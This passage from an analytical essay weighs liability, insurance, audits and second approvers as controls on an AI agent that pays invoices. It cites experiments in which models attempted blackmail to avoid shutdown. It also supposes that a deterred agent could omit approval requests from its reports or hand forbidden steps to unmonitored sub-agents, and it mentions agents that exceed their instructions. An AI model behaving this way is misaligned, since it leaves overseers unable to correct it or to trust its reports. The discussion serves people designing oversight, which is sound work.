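With t = 1 and m = 1, this is the cost that a potential injurer minimises in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005). Raising m can make up for a low t, but only until mh reaches y. So double damages work on the firm with untraced losses only if it is fairly rich. With t = 0.5 and m = 2, the firm needs about $533,000 in assets before the check is worth $4,000 to it.

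| The manufacturer's situation | Yearly saving from the check | Does it spend $4,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for every theft in full | $6,000 | Yes |
| Investigators trace half of thefts | $3,000 | No |
| Investigators trace half, courts double the damages, firm has ample assets | $6,000 | Yes |
| Firm has $200,000 | $3,000 | No |
| Firm has $200,000, courts double the damages | $3,000 | No |
| Firm has $200,000 and compulsory full insurance, insurer can verify the check | $6,000 | Yes |
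| Firm has $200,000 and compulsory full insurance, insurer cannot verify the check | $0 | No |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes untraced losses, which scale down a firm's payments, from missing assets, which cap them. Economists had long treated the two as the same problem. The difference is greatest for safeguards that make a loss smaller but no less likely. Suppose the manufacturer could limit how many records the agent can open, so that a theft takes $200,000 instead of $400,000. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the limit saves an expected $4,000 a year. A firm that pays for half of all thefts keeps $2,000 of that, but a firm with only $200,000 in assets keeps none, because either theft would bankrupt it. Spending limits and sandboxes work the same way, so firms with few assets may have especially little reason to adopt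 them.

A judgment-proof firm can have more incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability. If the manufacturer hires the clerk, a negligence rule frees it from all liability, even for the thefts that still happen. With $200,000 in assets, it therefore saves 2% of that amount instead of 1.5%. The saving is $4,000, exactly what the clerk costs, so a slightly richer firm would hire the clerk. Under strict liability, the firm would need assets of about $267,000.

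Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that this advantage can disappear in a real court. A negligent firm may escape liability for an accident that would have happened even with proper care. With the clerk in place, the chance of theft would have been 0.5% instead of 2%. If the court can identify the thefts that would have happened anyway, the firm saves only $3,000 by hiring the clerk, as under strict liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can even produce more care than negligence when spending on precautions reduces the assets available for damages.

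A firm can save money by keeping poor logs. If the manufacturer has ample assets but no clerk, its expected liability is $8,000 a year when its logs let investigators trace every theft, and $4,000 when they can trace only half. A court could remove this incentive by presuming the firm responsible whenever it failed to keep the required records.

### What compulsory insurance adds

A firm with $200,000 has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for a $400,000 theft would cost $8,000 a year at a fair price, and half of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the firm's suppliers. The law can require the firm to insure.

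The effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can verify that a clerk checks the files, it will charge $2,000 for a firm with the check and $8,000 for a firm without, so paying the clerk saves the firm $6,000 in premiums. If the insurer cannot verify this, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm gains nothing from the check. Insurance can then reduce care, because an uninsured firm with $200,000 at stake would pay $2,500 for the same protection to save $3,000, while the insured firm would not.

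Even then, the suppliers get their money back, and the firm has to consider more carefully whether to use the agent. Without insurance or a clerk, the firm expects to pay $4,000 a year in damages, so it will use an agent that saves $5,000 in wages even though the agent causes $8,000 of expected harm. If the firm had to pay an $8,000 premium, it would not use the agent, because the premium would exceed the savings.

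Shavell suggested in 1986 that insurers can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer could probably confirm that the manufacturer's software holds every outgoing file until a clerk approves it, but it would be much harder to find out whether the clerk reads the files. Insurers could also face many claims at once, because one new attack could work against every client that uses the same model.

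The law could also require firms to have a minimum level of assets before they use an agent. This does not weaken the incentive to take care, but it excludes some firms whose use of the agent would do more good than harm, so in Shavell's 2005 model the best minimum is always below the possible harm. In the invoice case, a minimum of about $267,000 would be enough to get the firm to hire the clerk. Compulsory insurance also excludes firms that cannot afford the premium, though a firm can often borrow against expected profits.

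Criminal liability can deter where damages do not, because managers of a firm with few assets may still fear prison. A regulator could also require specific checks, if it knows which ones are worthwhile.

### Vicarious liability when the agent is software

Under vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, an employer usually has to pay for the harm an employee wrongfully causes while doing the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is one answer to the judgment-proof problem, because most clerks could never repay $400,000 and their employer often can. According to Shavell, extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control the person who causes the harm.

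Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, applies the analogy to AI and argues for strict liability on the people behind it. The analogy is attractive because the manufacturer, like an employer, chose the agent, gave it work and profits from it. It is inexact because vicarious liability normally adds a second defendant to an employee who is personally liable, while software has no assets and no court can hold it liable. Vicarious liability also usually requires a wrong by the employee, such as failing to take reasonable care, and software has no legal duty to take care.

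Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts compare the software's conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who designed or used the software responsible if it falls short. A court then wouldn't have to decide what the software intended or whether it had duties of its own. If liability depended on the software's intentions, a firm could escape liability for intentional wrongs by replacing a person with a program.

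How well the rules on employers' liability fit an AI agent depends on how its authorization failed. An employer is generally not liable when an employee pursues a private purpose unconnected with the job. An agent that oversteps its authority to clear a backlog of invoices is still doing the manufacturer's work, so the rules fit overreach fairly well. The fit is less clear when a criminal misdirects the agent, because the agent is then serving the criminal while apparently doing its job. If a thief uses a stolen key, the agent may have done nothing, and a claim against the manufacturer would have to rest on its own failure to protect the key.

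Liability can also be hard to assign when the legal test depends on control. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts sub-agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user gave only a general, lawful instruction. Vicarious liability for copyright infringement requires the "right and ability to supervise", which the user may lack because the agents worked alone.

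A test like this could reward a firm for supervising less. If a court would hold the manufacturer liable only when it supervised its agent, hiring the clerk would cost $4,000 and expose the firm to another $2,000 of expected liability. Leaving the agent unsupervised would cost the firm nothing, although the suppliers' expected loss would be $8,000.

Courts can avoid this result by asking whether the firm had the right to control the agent, whether or not it used that right. The manufacturer, for example, can withdraw the agent's credential at any time. Agency law also makes principals liable for their own negligence in choosing or supervising an agent, so a court could treat the lack of supervision as the fault. These arguments work well against a firm that sets an agent's permissions, but less well against a consumer who taps "Yes" when an app offers to improve the internet connection. *How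 to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes a story in which a consumer does this and the FBI arrives three months later, because some of the agents involved had used a defence contractor's network without permission.

### Deployers, developers or both

The debate about who should pay for harm caused by AI agents is still almost entirely theoretical. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles from 2020 to 2025, and nearly all were conceptual or legal analysis.

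Deployers are the obvious candidates for liability, because they choose the agent's permissions and know best what a mistake would cost. For example, only the manufacturer, as the deployer, can make its agent go through a clerk to reach the suppliers' records. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reject the excuse that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it comes about, and published incidents have already shown that agents exceed their instructions.

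Blycha and colleagues are more cautious about making deployers strictly liable, because firms with no practical way to manage or insure the exposure may decide not to use agents at all. In Shavell's model that is sometimes the right result, since a firm should give up an agent that does more harm than good. But if insurers know so little about the risk that they charge far more than the expected loss, firms may also give up agents that are worth using.

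Developers have a different advantage because one improvement to a model can protect everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers run the same model and each faces a 2% annual chance of a $400,000 theft. A change in training that halves the chance would save them $4 million a year. No single manufacturer would pay more than $4,000 a year for it, but a developer liable for all the thefts would have good reason to spend $1 million. Mellafe Zuvic's tests, in which cheaper models attempted unauthorized actions about three times as often as flagship models, suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. Large developers can also pay damages that would bankrupt a small deployer. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using liability, including punitive damages, to make developers take account of very large risks as well.

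However, a developer usually does not know what permissions a deployer will grant. If the developer has to pay for every theft, the manufacturer has no reason to hire the clerk. The developer could require the clerk in its contract, or charge careless customers more, but like an insurer, it would have to check what thousands of customers do. This is even harder for a developer that has published its model's weights, because anyone can run a copy without a contract.

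Since both parties can reduce the risk, sharing the liability seems natural. Mukherjee and Chang propose a causal map of each incident, which courts could use to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. They would treat the agent's observable design as evidence about the people who shaped it. For example, its safety features would help show whether those people took reasonable care.

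Dividing the damages can weaken deterrence. If the manufacturer and the developer each pay half of every loss, the clerk's check saves the manufacturer only $3,000, so the manufacturer does not hire the clerk. The effect is the same as if half the thefts went untraced. A better rule would make whichever party skipped a worthwhile precaution pay the whole loss. A party that expects the other to be careful would then have a full incentive to be careful too. If both were careless, the victim could collect everything from whichever party had the money, and the two could divide the loss between themselves afterwards. This rule requires courts to know which precautions were worthwhile.

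### Assets or legal identity for the agent

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable will not be enough, even if everyone can find and sue the right person. Careful developers and deployers may still be unable to predict an agent's decisions, and if they watched every step, the agent would save them little work. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Wal-Mart may sometimes deserve part of the blame, but it would be strange if the law could punish Wal-Mart but not the employee.

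One proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own money and computing power, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate that investigators could trace to the human owners. The AI systems in charge would need the company's resources for almost any goal they had, so the risk of having to pay damages would give them a reason to avoid harm and to give control only to other systems that shared their goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their money and fail.

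*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower case, for agents with no identifiable owner. It describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent causes harm, there is nobody to sue. Courts faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were far away or hid behind other companies, and maritime law let them arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds.

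One objection is that legal identity could shield the people behind the agent from liability. A firm could give an A-corp $200,000, let it risk $400,000 in losses, and lose no more than the $200,000. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar arrangement in Roman law. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and creditors could claim only up to its value unless the master had ordered the transaction. Arbel and colleagues would keep human owners liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Requiring a minimum level of assets or insurance would also help.

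A more basic problem is that the certificate is itself a credential. A thief who copied it could act as the A-corp, and investigators who followed the official record would reach the wrong owner. An A-corp would therefore still need a second approver, with a separate key, for large payments.

### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law and refuse illegal instructions from their principals. If this worked, it would prevent harm without anyone having to find the agent, prove fault or collect damages. It would also apply when a principal wants to break the law and uses an agent because a human employee might refuse.

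Blycha and colleagues describe software that could support such a system. The software would register every agent to an identified legal person and check its actions in real time against machine-readable versions of the relevant laws and contracts.

Many authorization failures would still happen even if agents were sincerely committed to obeying the law. The agent that pays the criminal believes it is paying a supplier, and paying an invoice that a manager had put on hold is not usually a crime. An agent can also misread the law, particularly when the answer depends on facts it does not have. And developers will be more willing to pay for designing and testing agents that obey the law if they are liable for agents that do not. The proposal therefore works better as a complement to liability than as a replacement.

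### Deterring a person and deterring a model

Most of these rules work by influencing people. If the manufacturer hires a clerk because it fears a lawsuit, the threat has worked even though the agent has no information about it. Similarly, a fine deters a company because the people who run it may lose money or their jobs.

Deterring the model itself is a different matter. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, will work as well on AI agents whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret. For a penalty to deter a model in Becker's sense, several things would have to be true:

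1. The model takes the penalty into account when it decides. An employee may remember a colleague's dismissal for years, but a model has only its training and whatever is in front of it during the task.
2. The penalty interferes with something the model's choices actually aim at. A fine is no threat to software that has no use for money.
3. The penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Deleting one copy may mean little if a thousand identical copies keep running, or if the copy was going to disappear at the end of the task anyway.
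4. The model expects detection to be likely enough, and can respond by choosing a permitted action or asking for help.

Arbel and colleagues think capable agents will meet these conditions if the law gives them stable identities and resources to lose. Their argument requires an agent to pursue goals and adjust to obstacles, but not to be conscious. As evidence that models have goals of their own, they cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. The experiments make it plausible that a threat can affect what a model does, but they don't show that it would make the model more law-abiding, since the models responded to the threat by behaving worse.

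A model can behave better for reasons other than deterrence. Giving it low rewards for bad outputs during training changes its later behavior, but this need not involve any expectation of a penalty. A warning in the agent's instructions might also work only because models tend to follow instructions. An experimenter could test for deterrence by keeping the prohibition the same and varying the stated chance of detection and size of the penalty. It would be evidence of deterrence if the model misbehaved less as the expected penalty rose, but not if the prohibition worked just as well without the threat.

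Even a model that responded to penalties might pay the criminal, because it would not have detected the fraud. A penalty for mistakes could at best make it check more often, for example by asking a clerk to phone the supplier. Deterrence is more useful when the agent recognises that an action is forbidden but is inclined to take it anyway.

Such a model could also reduce its expected penalty by making detection less likely. It might leave an approval request out of its report, or pass the forbidden step to a sub-agent that nobody monitors. A firm that hoped to deter its agent would therefore have even more need for a log the agent could not edit.

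## Experiments with people: second approvers, access logs and audits

In one experiment, adding a second person made corruption more common. People who decide together can change each other's behaviour, but the formula for two reviewers uses a fixed error rate for each reviewer. With fixed rates, a second approver at worst adds nothing, which happens when both reviewers always make the same mistakes.

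### Bribing one official or two

Anti-corruption guidelines often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it in Munich with 192 participants who played a bribery game for money. A briber offered an official up to 12 units, and the experimenter tripled the offer. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost "the public" 24, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same partners played ten rounds.

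Some bribers dealt with one official and others with a pair. The officials in a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the corrupt deal didn't go ahead, so either official could veto it.

Single officials completed 25% of possible corrupt deals. If two officials had each independently agreed to 25% of deals, they would have completed about 6%. Pairs actually completed 47% when each official received the full bribe (p = 0.034 compared with single officials) and 42% when they split it (p = 0.002 or 0.042, depending on which group of single officials is the comparison).

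Schikora thinks the pairs were better at planning ahead. In any one round, an official earns most by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return, but a cheated briber will probably stop paying. Pairs were more likely than single officials to return the favour and keep receiving bribes when the bribes were large, but were no more corrupt when they were small.

This explanation also makes the result weaker evidence against the four-eyes principle than it looks. Schikora counted a deal as failed whether the official rejected the bribe or kept it without doing the favour, so part of the gap may only mean that pairs cheated bribers less often. Each version of the game had only 12 to 24 separate groups. Nobody risked being caught, and the 4-unit cost of the favour represented that risk instead.

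Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one*, put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Adding a person can therefore increase or reduce corruption, even in closely related games.

### Partners who lie together

Many more experiments have studied partners who can both profit from a lie. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. Groups averaged 36% on a scale where 0% is honest reporting and 100% is the most profitable lie possible.

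The most common task in the collection works rather like an approval. One player rolls a die in private and reports the number. A second player sees the report, rolls another die and reports the result. If the two reports match, both players get paid, and higher numbers pay more. An honest second player would report a match about 17% of the time. Across 32 conditions, second players reported one 52% of the time. Pairs reported a double six, the most profitable result, in 28% of rounds, compared with about 3% expected from honest pairs.

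Partners also tended to behave alike. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of second players reported a match in every round, compared with 26% when the first player did not. So it matters who the partners are. In an experiment by Gross and De Dreu that Leib and colleagues include, pairs of people who had followed rules in an earlier test scored 16% on the lying scale, while pairs of rule-breakers scored 41%.

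Across all the tasks, groups lied about 17 percentage points less when the lie hurt a third party (p = 0.036). This drop did not appear in tasks where one partner reports after the other, which are the closest to a clerk approving a payment. In those tasks, lying also rose by 1.3 points for each extra dollar the group could gain. Groups in field studies lied about 27 points less than groups in laboratories (p = 0.006), so the laboratory figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary workplaces.

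The blog Data Colada objects to averages of this kind. It criticised an earlier review of dishonesty experiments, from which Leib and colleagues adapted their scale, arguing that even studies with the same simple design differ too much to combine. This objection is a good reason to ignore the 36% average, but it applies less to the die-rolling results, which come from a single task with a clear benchmark for honest reporting.

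Leib and colleagues excluded every condition in which liars could be punished, and in most of those they kept, both partners gained equally. The evidence therefore applies best to an approver who shares in the profit and expects no penalty, such as a manager whose bonus depends on the deal under review. A clerk on a fixed salary who checks bank details has much less reason to go along with a false entry.

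### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. The second nurse gains nothing by letting a mistake through, so studies of this practice show how well a second person catches honest errors. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 such studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, but only three were randomised trials.

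| Trial | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric wards, Australia, 1992 | 129,234 doses | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse (interval 2.45 to 3.51), 2.12 with two (1.69 to 2.55) | Some errors came to light only if staff reported them |
| Insulin injections, US hospital, 2016 | 5,238 injections, 266 patients | Odds of an error with two nurses were 0.85 times the odds with one (0.59 to 1.21) | Nurses reported their own errors in the two-nurse group, but researchers searched patient records in the other |
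| Simulated patient, 2018 | 43 pairs of nurses | 9% noticed a wrong dose under single-checking, 33% under double-checking; for a wrong drug, 54% and 100% | The two groups handled different drugs |

The Australian trial found a real but small benefit of about one error avoided per 1,160 doses. In the insulin trial, self-reporting probably hid errors in the two-nurse group, which should have made double-checking look better than it was, yet the results were still consistent with no effect. The simulation found the largest effects but was too small to measure them precisely. Compared with single-checking, double-checking could plausibly have multiplied the odds of noticing a wrong dose by anywhere from 0.9 to 28.

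The second check is rarely independent, which is one reason for such modest results. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on 298 nurses observed giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses complied almost every time, but in 92.5% of cases one nurse told the other what to expect, for instance by reading out the dose. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Where required, double-checking had no clear association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21).

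Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps people check more carefully when they have doubts, but nurses who choose to do extra checks may also be more careful in general. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Interviews and observation help to explain why required checks become a formality. Koyama and colleagues describe nurses who each rely on the other to be careful, and junior nurses who do not correct a senior colleague's mistake. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague among the common obstacles. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, saw no point in rechecking an unchanged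 dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

The checks also take a lot of time. In the children's hospital, each one took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. If double-checking there prevented as many errors as in the 1992 trial, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. Only about 1% to 4% of such errors harm the patient. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) report in *Evaluating independent double checks* that error rates and harm did not change when a children's intensive care unit in the United States stopped requiring double checks for most drugs. The study compared the unit before and after the change, so something else may have improved at the same time. Halligan (2025) describes a British research programme that is preparing a randomised trial of the same change.

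In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agrees that good studies are scarce but thinks hospitals should still use independent checks selectively. Zhao and colleagues also recommend saving them for high-risk situations. This seems right, because preventing a rare catastrophic error could justify many hours of checking, and none of these studies was designed to detect one.

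### Approvers for an agent's payments

A clerk who approves an agent's payments is in much the same position as the second nurse. Nearly every payment is fine, the agent supplies the information about it, and the clerk has other work to do. If the manufacturer only requires a clerk's approval, it should expect clerks to follow the procedure almost every time but rarely check a payment independently.

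An approval step can work better if the approver has to check the details independently. When a supplier's bank details change, the software could ask the clerk to type in the account number the supplier gives by phone before showing the number the agent entered. The software would then compare the two, so the clerk could not complete the step just by agreeing with the agent. Requiring this only when bank details change would also keep it rare enough for people to take it seriously.

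The human evidence is a weaker guide when the approver is another AI agent, because an agent doesn't get tired or want a share of a bribe. But it may still be primed, since an approving model that reads the proposing model's explanation gets the conclusion along with the evidence. In Schikora's bribery game, each official could veto a deal, but one who opposed it at first had two chances to give in. To prevent this, a firm can make each approver's first verdict final and record it before the approvers exchange any messages. This adds almost no work, even if agents turn out not to persuade each other as people do.

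Firms can also copy the nurse simulation, in which researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. A manufacturer could add a few fake invoices to the queue each month and count how many get past the clerk, the approving agent or both. That would give it the error rates and the correlation for the two-reviewer formula, at least for the kinds of fraud it imitated.

### Warning staff who opened patient records

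Unlike a second approver, a log changes behaviour only if someone reads it and responds. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 medical staff at a large American academic medical centre who, between January and July 2018, opened the records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to view. The computer system let them in, so they are a close human parallel to an agent that uses a genuine credential for something its principal did not permit.

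The medical centre's monitoring system flagged each case. It picked 219 of the employees at random and emailed them the same night, saying it had identified them opening a record without a known work-related purpose, which violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no email. Four of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation during the study, compared with 90 of the others (40%). Including the first violation, warned employees averaged 1.02 violations and unwarned employees 2.45, a difference of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.85).

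The paper is labelled a nonrandomised trial, although it describes random selection and the trial's registration, *The effectiveness of email alerting on reducing employees unauthorized access*, lists it as randomised. The description of the statistical test refers to hospitals' Medicaid costs, which must be text from a different study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a monitoring vendor that sponsored the trial. These problems could not easily explain a gap between 2% and 40%, but a second trial at another hospital, run by people with no commercial interest in monitoring, would be useful.

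The log recorded both groups equally well, and 40% of the unwarned employees still reoffended, so the difference between the groups came from the warning email. The email may have worked by telling staff that someone was watching, by telling them that they had broken a rule, or both. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation. Many of these employees were probably following one person, perhaps a relative or a colleague. Some may not have realised that this was forbidden, so for them the email may have served more as information than as a threat.

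The medical centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so any deterrence came from people expecting a penalty. The trial cannot show whether monitoring prevents first offences, because everyone in it had already committed one.

With an AI agent, the warning email would make more sense addressed to the manager who granted the agent its access and can change its settings. The agent may not retain a warning from one task to the next, and a deployer who has noticed the problem can usually withdraw the permission instead of warning the agent.

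The detection method carries over better. The monitoring system compared each access with a record of who was treating the patient, so it did not need to judge anyone's motives. A manufacturer could likewise compare each payment with a list of invoices on hold, if someone keeps the list. Fast detection also matters. In the unwarned group, 27% of repeat violations came within ten days of the first, too soon for a monthly review to prevent many of them. An agent that handles hundreds of invoices a day could repeat a mistake within minutes.

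### Audits that people expect

Three large studies have tested whether audits change behaviour outside the laboratory. Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In some villages, chosen at random, officials were told before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

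To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the village's reported spending. In villages with the usual audit risk, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain lowered the missing share by about eight percentage points, with a standard error of about four. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average.

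In Becker's terms, the chance of an audit rose 25-fold, yet about two-thirds as much money still went missing. This is likely because the government's auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Olken's engineers could measure the theft because they examined the road itself. Some officials also changed their methods, and in the audited villages more of their relatives got jobs on the project.

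An auditor may also have reasons not to report violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

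For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (standard error about 0.10). The state regulator received the reports and could penalise a plant or shut it down, so accurate reports gave plants a reason to pollute less. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

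Brazil's federal government used public lotteries to decide which municipalities to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. They estimated that most of the reduction came from politicians' greater fear of legal and other consequences outside elections, and little of it from voters removing corrupt mayors.

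The effects in Indonesia and Brazil depended on officials having something to lose. Announcing audits in advance might likewise lead managers to take more care when they set an agent's permissions and approve its payments. Whether the agent itself would respond needs separate testing.

The lesson from Gujarat is about auditors' incentives, so it applies regardless of what an agent fears. If the team that runs the invoice agent also chooses and pays the auditor and decides which logs to hand over, the auditor has the same reasons to report good news as the auditors in Gujarat did. The manufacturer's board could instead choose the auditor, pay from a separate budget and have someone else recheck a random sample of the payments the auditor passed.

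An AI auditor would need the same arrangement. It does not depend on the fee, but the team could still try several models and keep the most lenient, or write instructions that steer it away from awkward cases. Repeat checks would expose this, as long as the checkers use evidence the agent did not write. In the road projects, they inspected the road itself. For a payment agent, they would look at the bank statement and the supplier's own report of what it received.

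## Comparisons across firms and legal changes: internal controls, liability and penalties

Researchers can rarely assign a law or an accounting system at random, so they usually compare firms that have an internal control with firms that do not, or follow firms, hospitals or states through a change that affected some before others.

### Fraud losses with and without controls

Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, with a median loss of $104,000 and a median of 12 months before anyone detected the fraud. For each of 18 controls, it compares organisations that had the control with organisations that did not. Six of them show the range:

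| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 |
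| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 |

Separation of duties is not one of the 18 controls. ACFE associates both surprise audits and codes of conduct with losses half as large, but does not claim that either causes the reduction. It is hard to believe that a code prevents as much loss as an unannounced inspection. Organisations with a code probably differ in other ways, and are often larger. Larger organisations are more likely to have each of the controls. For example, 52% of those with at least 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones.

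A sample of detected frauds can also overstate a control's effect. Suppose two groups of firms each suffer the same five frauds, three of $20,000 and two of $200,000. The firms without surprise audits discover both large frauds and one small one, so their median known loss is $200,000. The firms with audits discover all five, so their median is $20,000. The audits appear to cut the median loss by 90%, although they prevented nothing. Such a sample can instead understate a control's effect, because it excludes frauds that the control prevented entirely.

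Each member surveyed also reported only the largest case they had recently investigated, and the case was included only if they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore excludes frauds that nobody could trace, which may be a large share of the harm that AI agents do.

The figures on collusion fit the theory of separation of duties a little better. Two or more people were involved in 49% of cases. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more, perhaps because people working together can get around controls that would stop one of them. But some large thefts may need more people. In 19% of cases, the main weakness was that somebody had overridden an existing control. The manufacturer with the invoice agent therefore has reason to check who can switch off the approval step, as well as whether the step exists.

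### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year and disclose any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) found that a lack of separation of duties was one of the common types of material weakness.

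In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality*, Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) found that companies reporting weak controls also had less reliable accruals, the estimated parts of earnings, such as money that customers still owe. Accruals improved once an auditor confirmed that the company had fixed the weaknesses. Permanent differences between companies can't explain that improvement, because it was measured within the same company over time, but a new finance director could have both repaired the controls and made better estimates.

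Weak controls can also be an early sign of fraud. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) found that companies with material weaknesses were more likely to have fraud revealed later. Most of this association came from company-wide weaknesses rather than flaws in a particular process. Some of it may arise because investigators look harder at companies that have admitted to a weakness.

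A size threshold allows a better comparison, because companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared small companies that had to comply with similar ones that did not. Compliance led to more cautious earnings reports, but its costs lowered the market value of small companies on balance. Some companies may have deliberately stayed below the threshold, which would make the two groups less alike.

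Congress later permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's opinion. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that this saved the companies $388 million in audit fees but lowered their earnings by $719 million because they did not repair control weaknesses. The earnings figure depends on a statistical model of which companies had unreported weaknesses.

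Unreported weaknesses seem to be common. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of poor controls, and found that only a minority had disclosed the weakness at the time. A deployer's statement that its agents' payments need a second approval is therefore weak evidence for its suppliers or insurer, and an outside test of the approval step would be stronger evidence. However, these studies measure the accuracy of published accounts and provide little evidence of how many bad payments the controls stopped.

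### Theft monitoring in restaurants

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied a control aimed directly at theft. Five firms installed software in 392 restaurants to search sales records for signs that staff were stealing. The restaurants started using it on different dates, so the effect could be estimated as

(change in restaurants that have just installed it) − (change over the same weeks in restaurants that have not).

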